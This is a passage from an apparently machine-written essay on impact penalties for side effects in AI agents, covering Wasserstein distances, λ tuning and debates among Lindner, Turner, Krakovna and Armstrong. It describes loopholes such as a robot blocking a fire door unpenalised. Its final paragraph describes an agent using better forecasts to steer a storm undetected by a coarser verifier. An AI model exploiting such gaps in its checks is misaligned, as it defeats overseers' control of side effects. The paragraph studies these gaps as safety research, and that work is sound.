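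With γ = 1, the penalty ignores intermediate states, which makes many tasks easier. A robot can push the chair 4 metres aside, deliver the parcel and push the chair back, and only the parcel's move adds to the penalty. It could also block a fire door for an hour without a penalty if it clears the door before the end. The agent still has a reason to return a rescued vase to the belt, and the penalty excludes damage that appears after the final step. A limit on W₁ at every time t prevents the robot from blocking the door, but may also prevent it from moving the chair at all.

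### Objections to impact penalties

Lindner and colleagues argue that the useful range of λ may be narrow and hard to find. A common procedure is to start with a high λ, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does the task. In the parcel example, lowering λ from 4.4 to 0.4 in one step takes the robot from inaction straight to the direct plan. Designers can also choose λ before they see how the agent behaves, by interpreting it as the steepest error in the proxy reward, but they still need to estimate how steep that error is. Turner and colleagues had loosely described λ as how wrong the designer thinks the reward might be, and with W₁ this description is exact. Turner and Saxena (2022) justify side-effect penalties differently in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. They define a decision problem with hidden information whose solution trades the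 proxy reward against the ability to do a range of future tasks.

Another dispute concerns how much information about the world a measure needs. In the discussion below Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong wrote that a pedestrian's death is bad while a pigeon flying off the road is fine, and that a measure needs semantic structure to distinguish them. Vika replied that a measure based on lost options already distinguishes them, because killing a pedestrian removes more options. Turner agreed that options capture much of what matters, but pointed out that a vase broken on the other side of the planet would never affect an agent's attainable utilities. A distance between states would count that vase if the model includes it, but the designer has to build the semantic structure into the ground metric by assigning a large distance to the pedestrian's death and a small one to the pigeon's flight.

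In a chaotic world, ordinary movement can eventually change the weather, so a penalty that compares single histories discourages every action. Lowering λ until the agent moves may leave the penalty too weak to prevent real damage. Describing the world in less detail doesn't solve this, since even a coarse description includes the weather. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities that average over all outside disturbances, but knew of no concrete method for doing so. Measuring W₁ between state distributions is one way to do it. Effects that the model can't predict, such as those on the weather, barely change these distributions, so the agent can move.

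This solution fails if the model predicts perfectly, because each distribution then shrinks to a single history and every movement has a large impact again. Lindner and colleagues warn that agents that predict consequences in detail will have a stronger incentive to do nothing. A verifier could avoid this by using a less precise model than the agent's. But the agent could then use its better forecasts to choose movements that steer a storm, while the verifier's model treats their effect on the weather as random.
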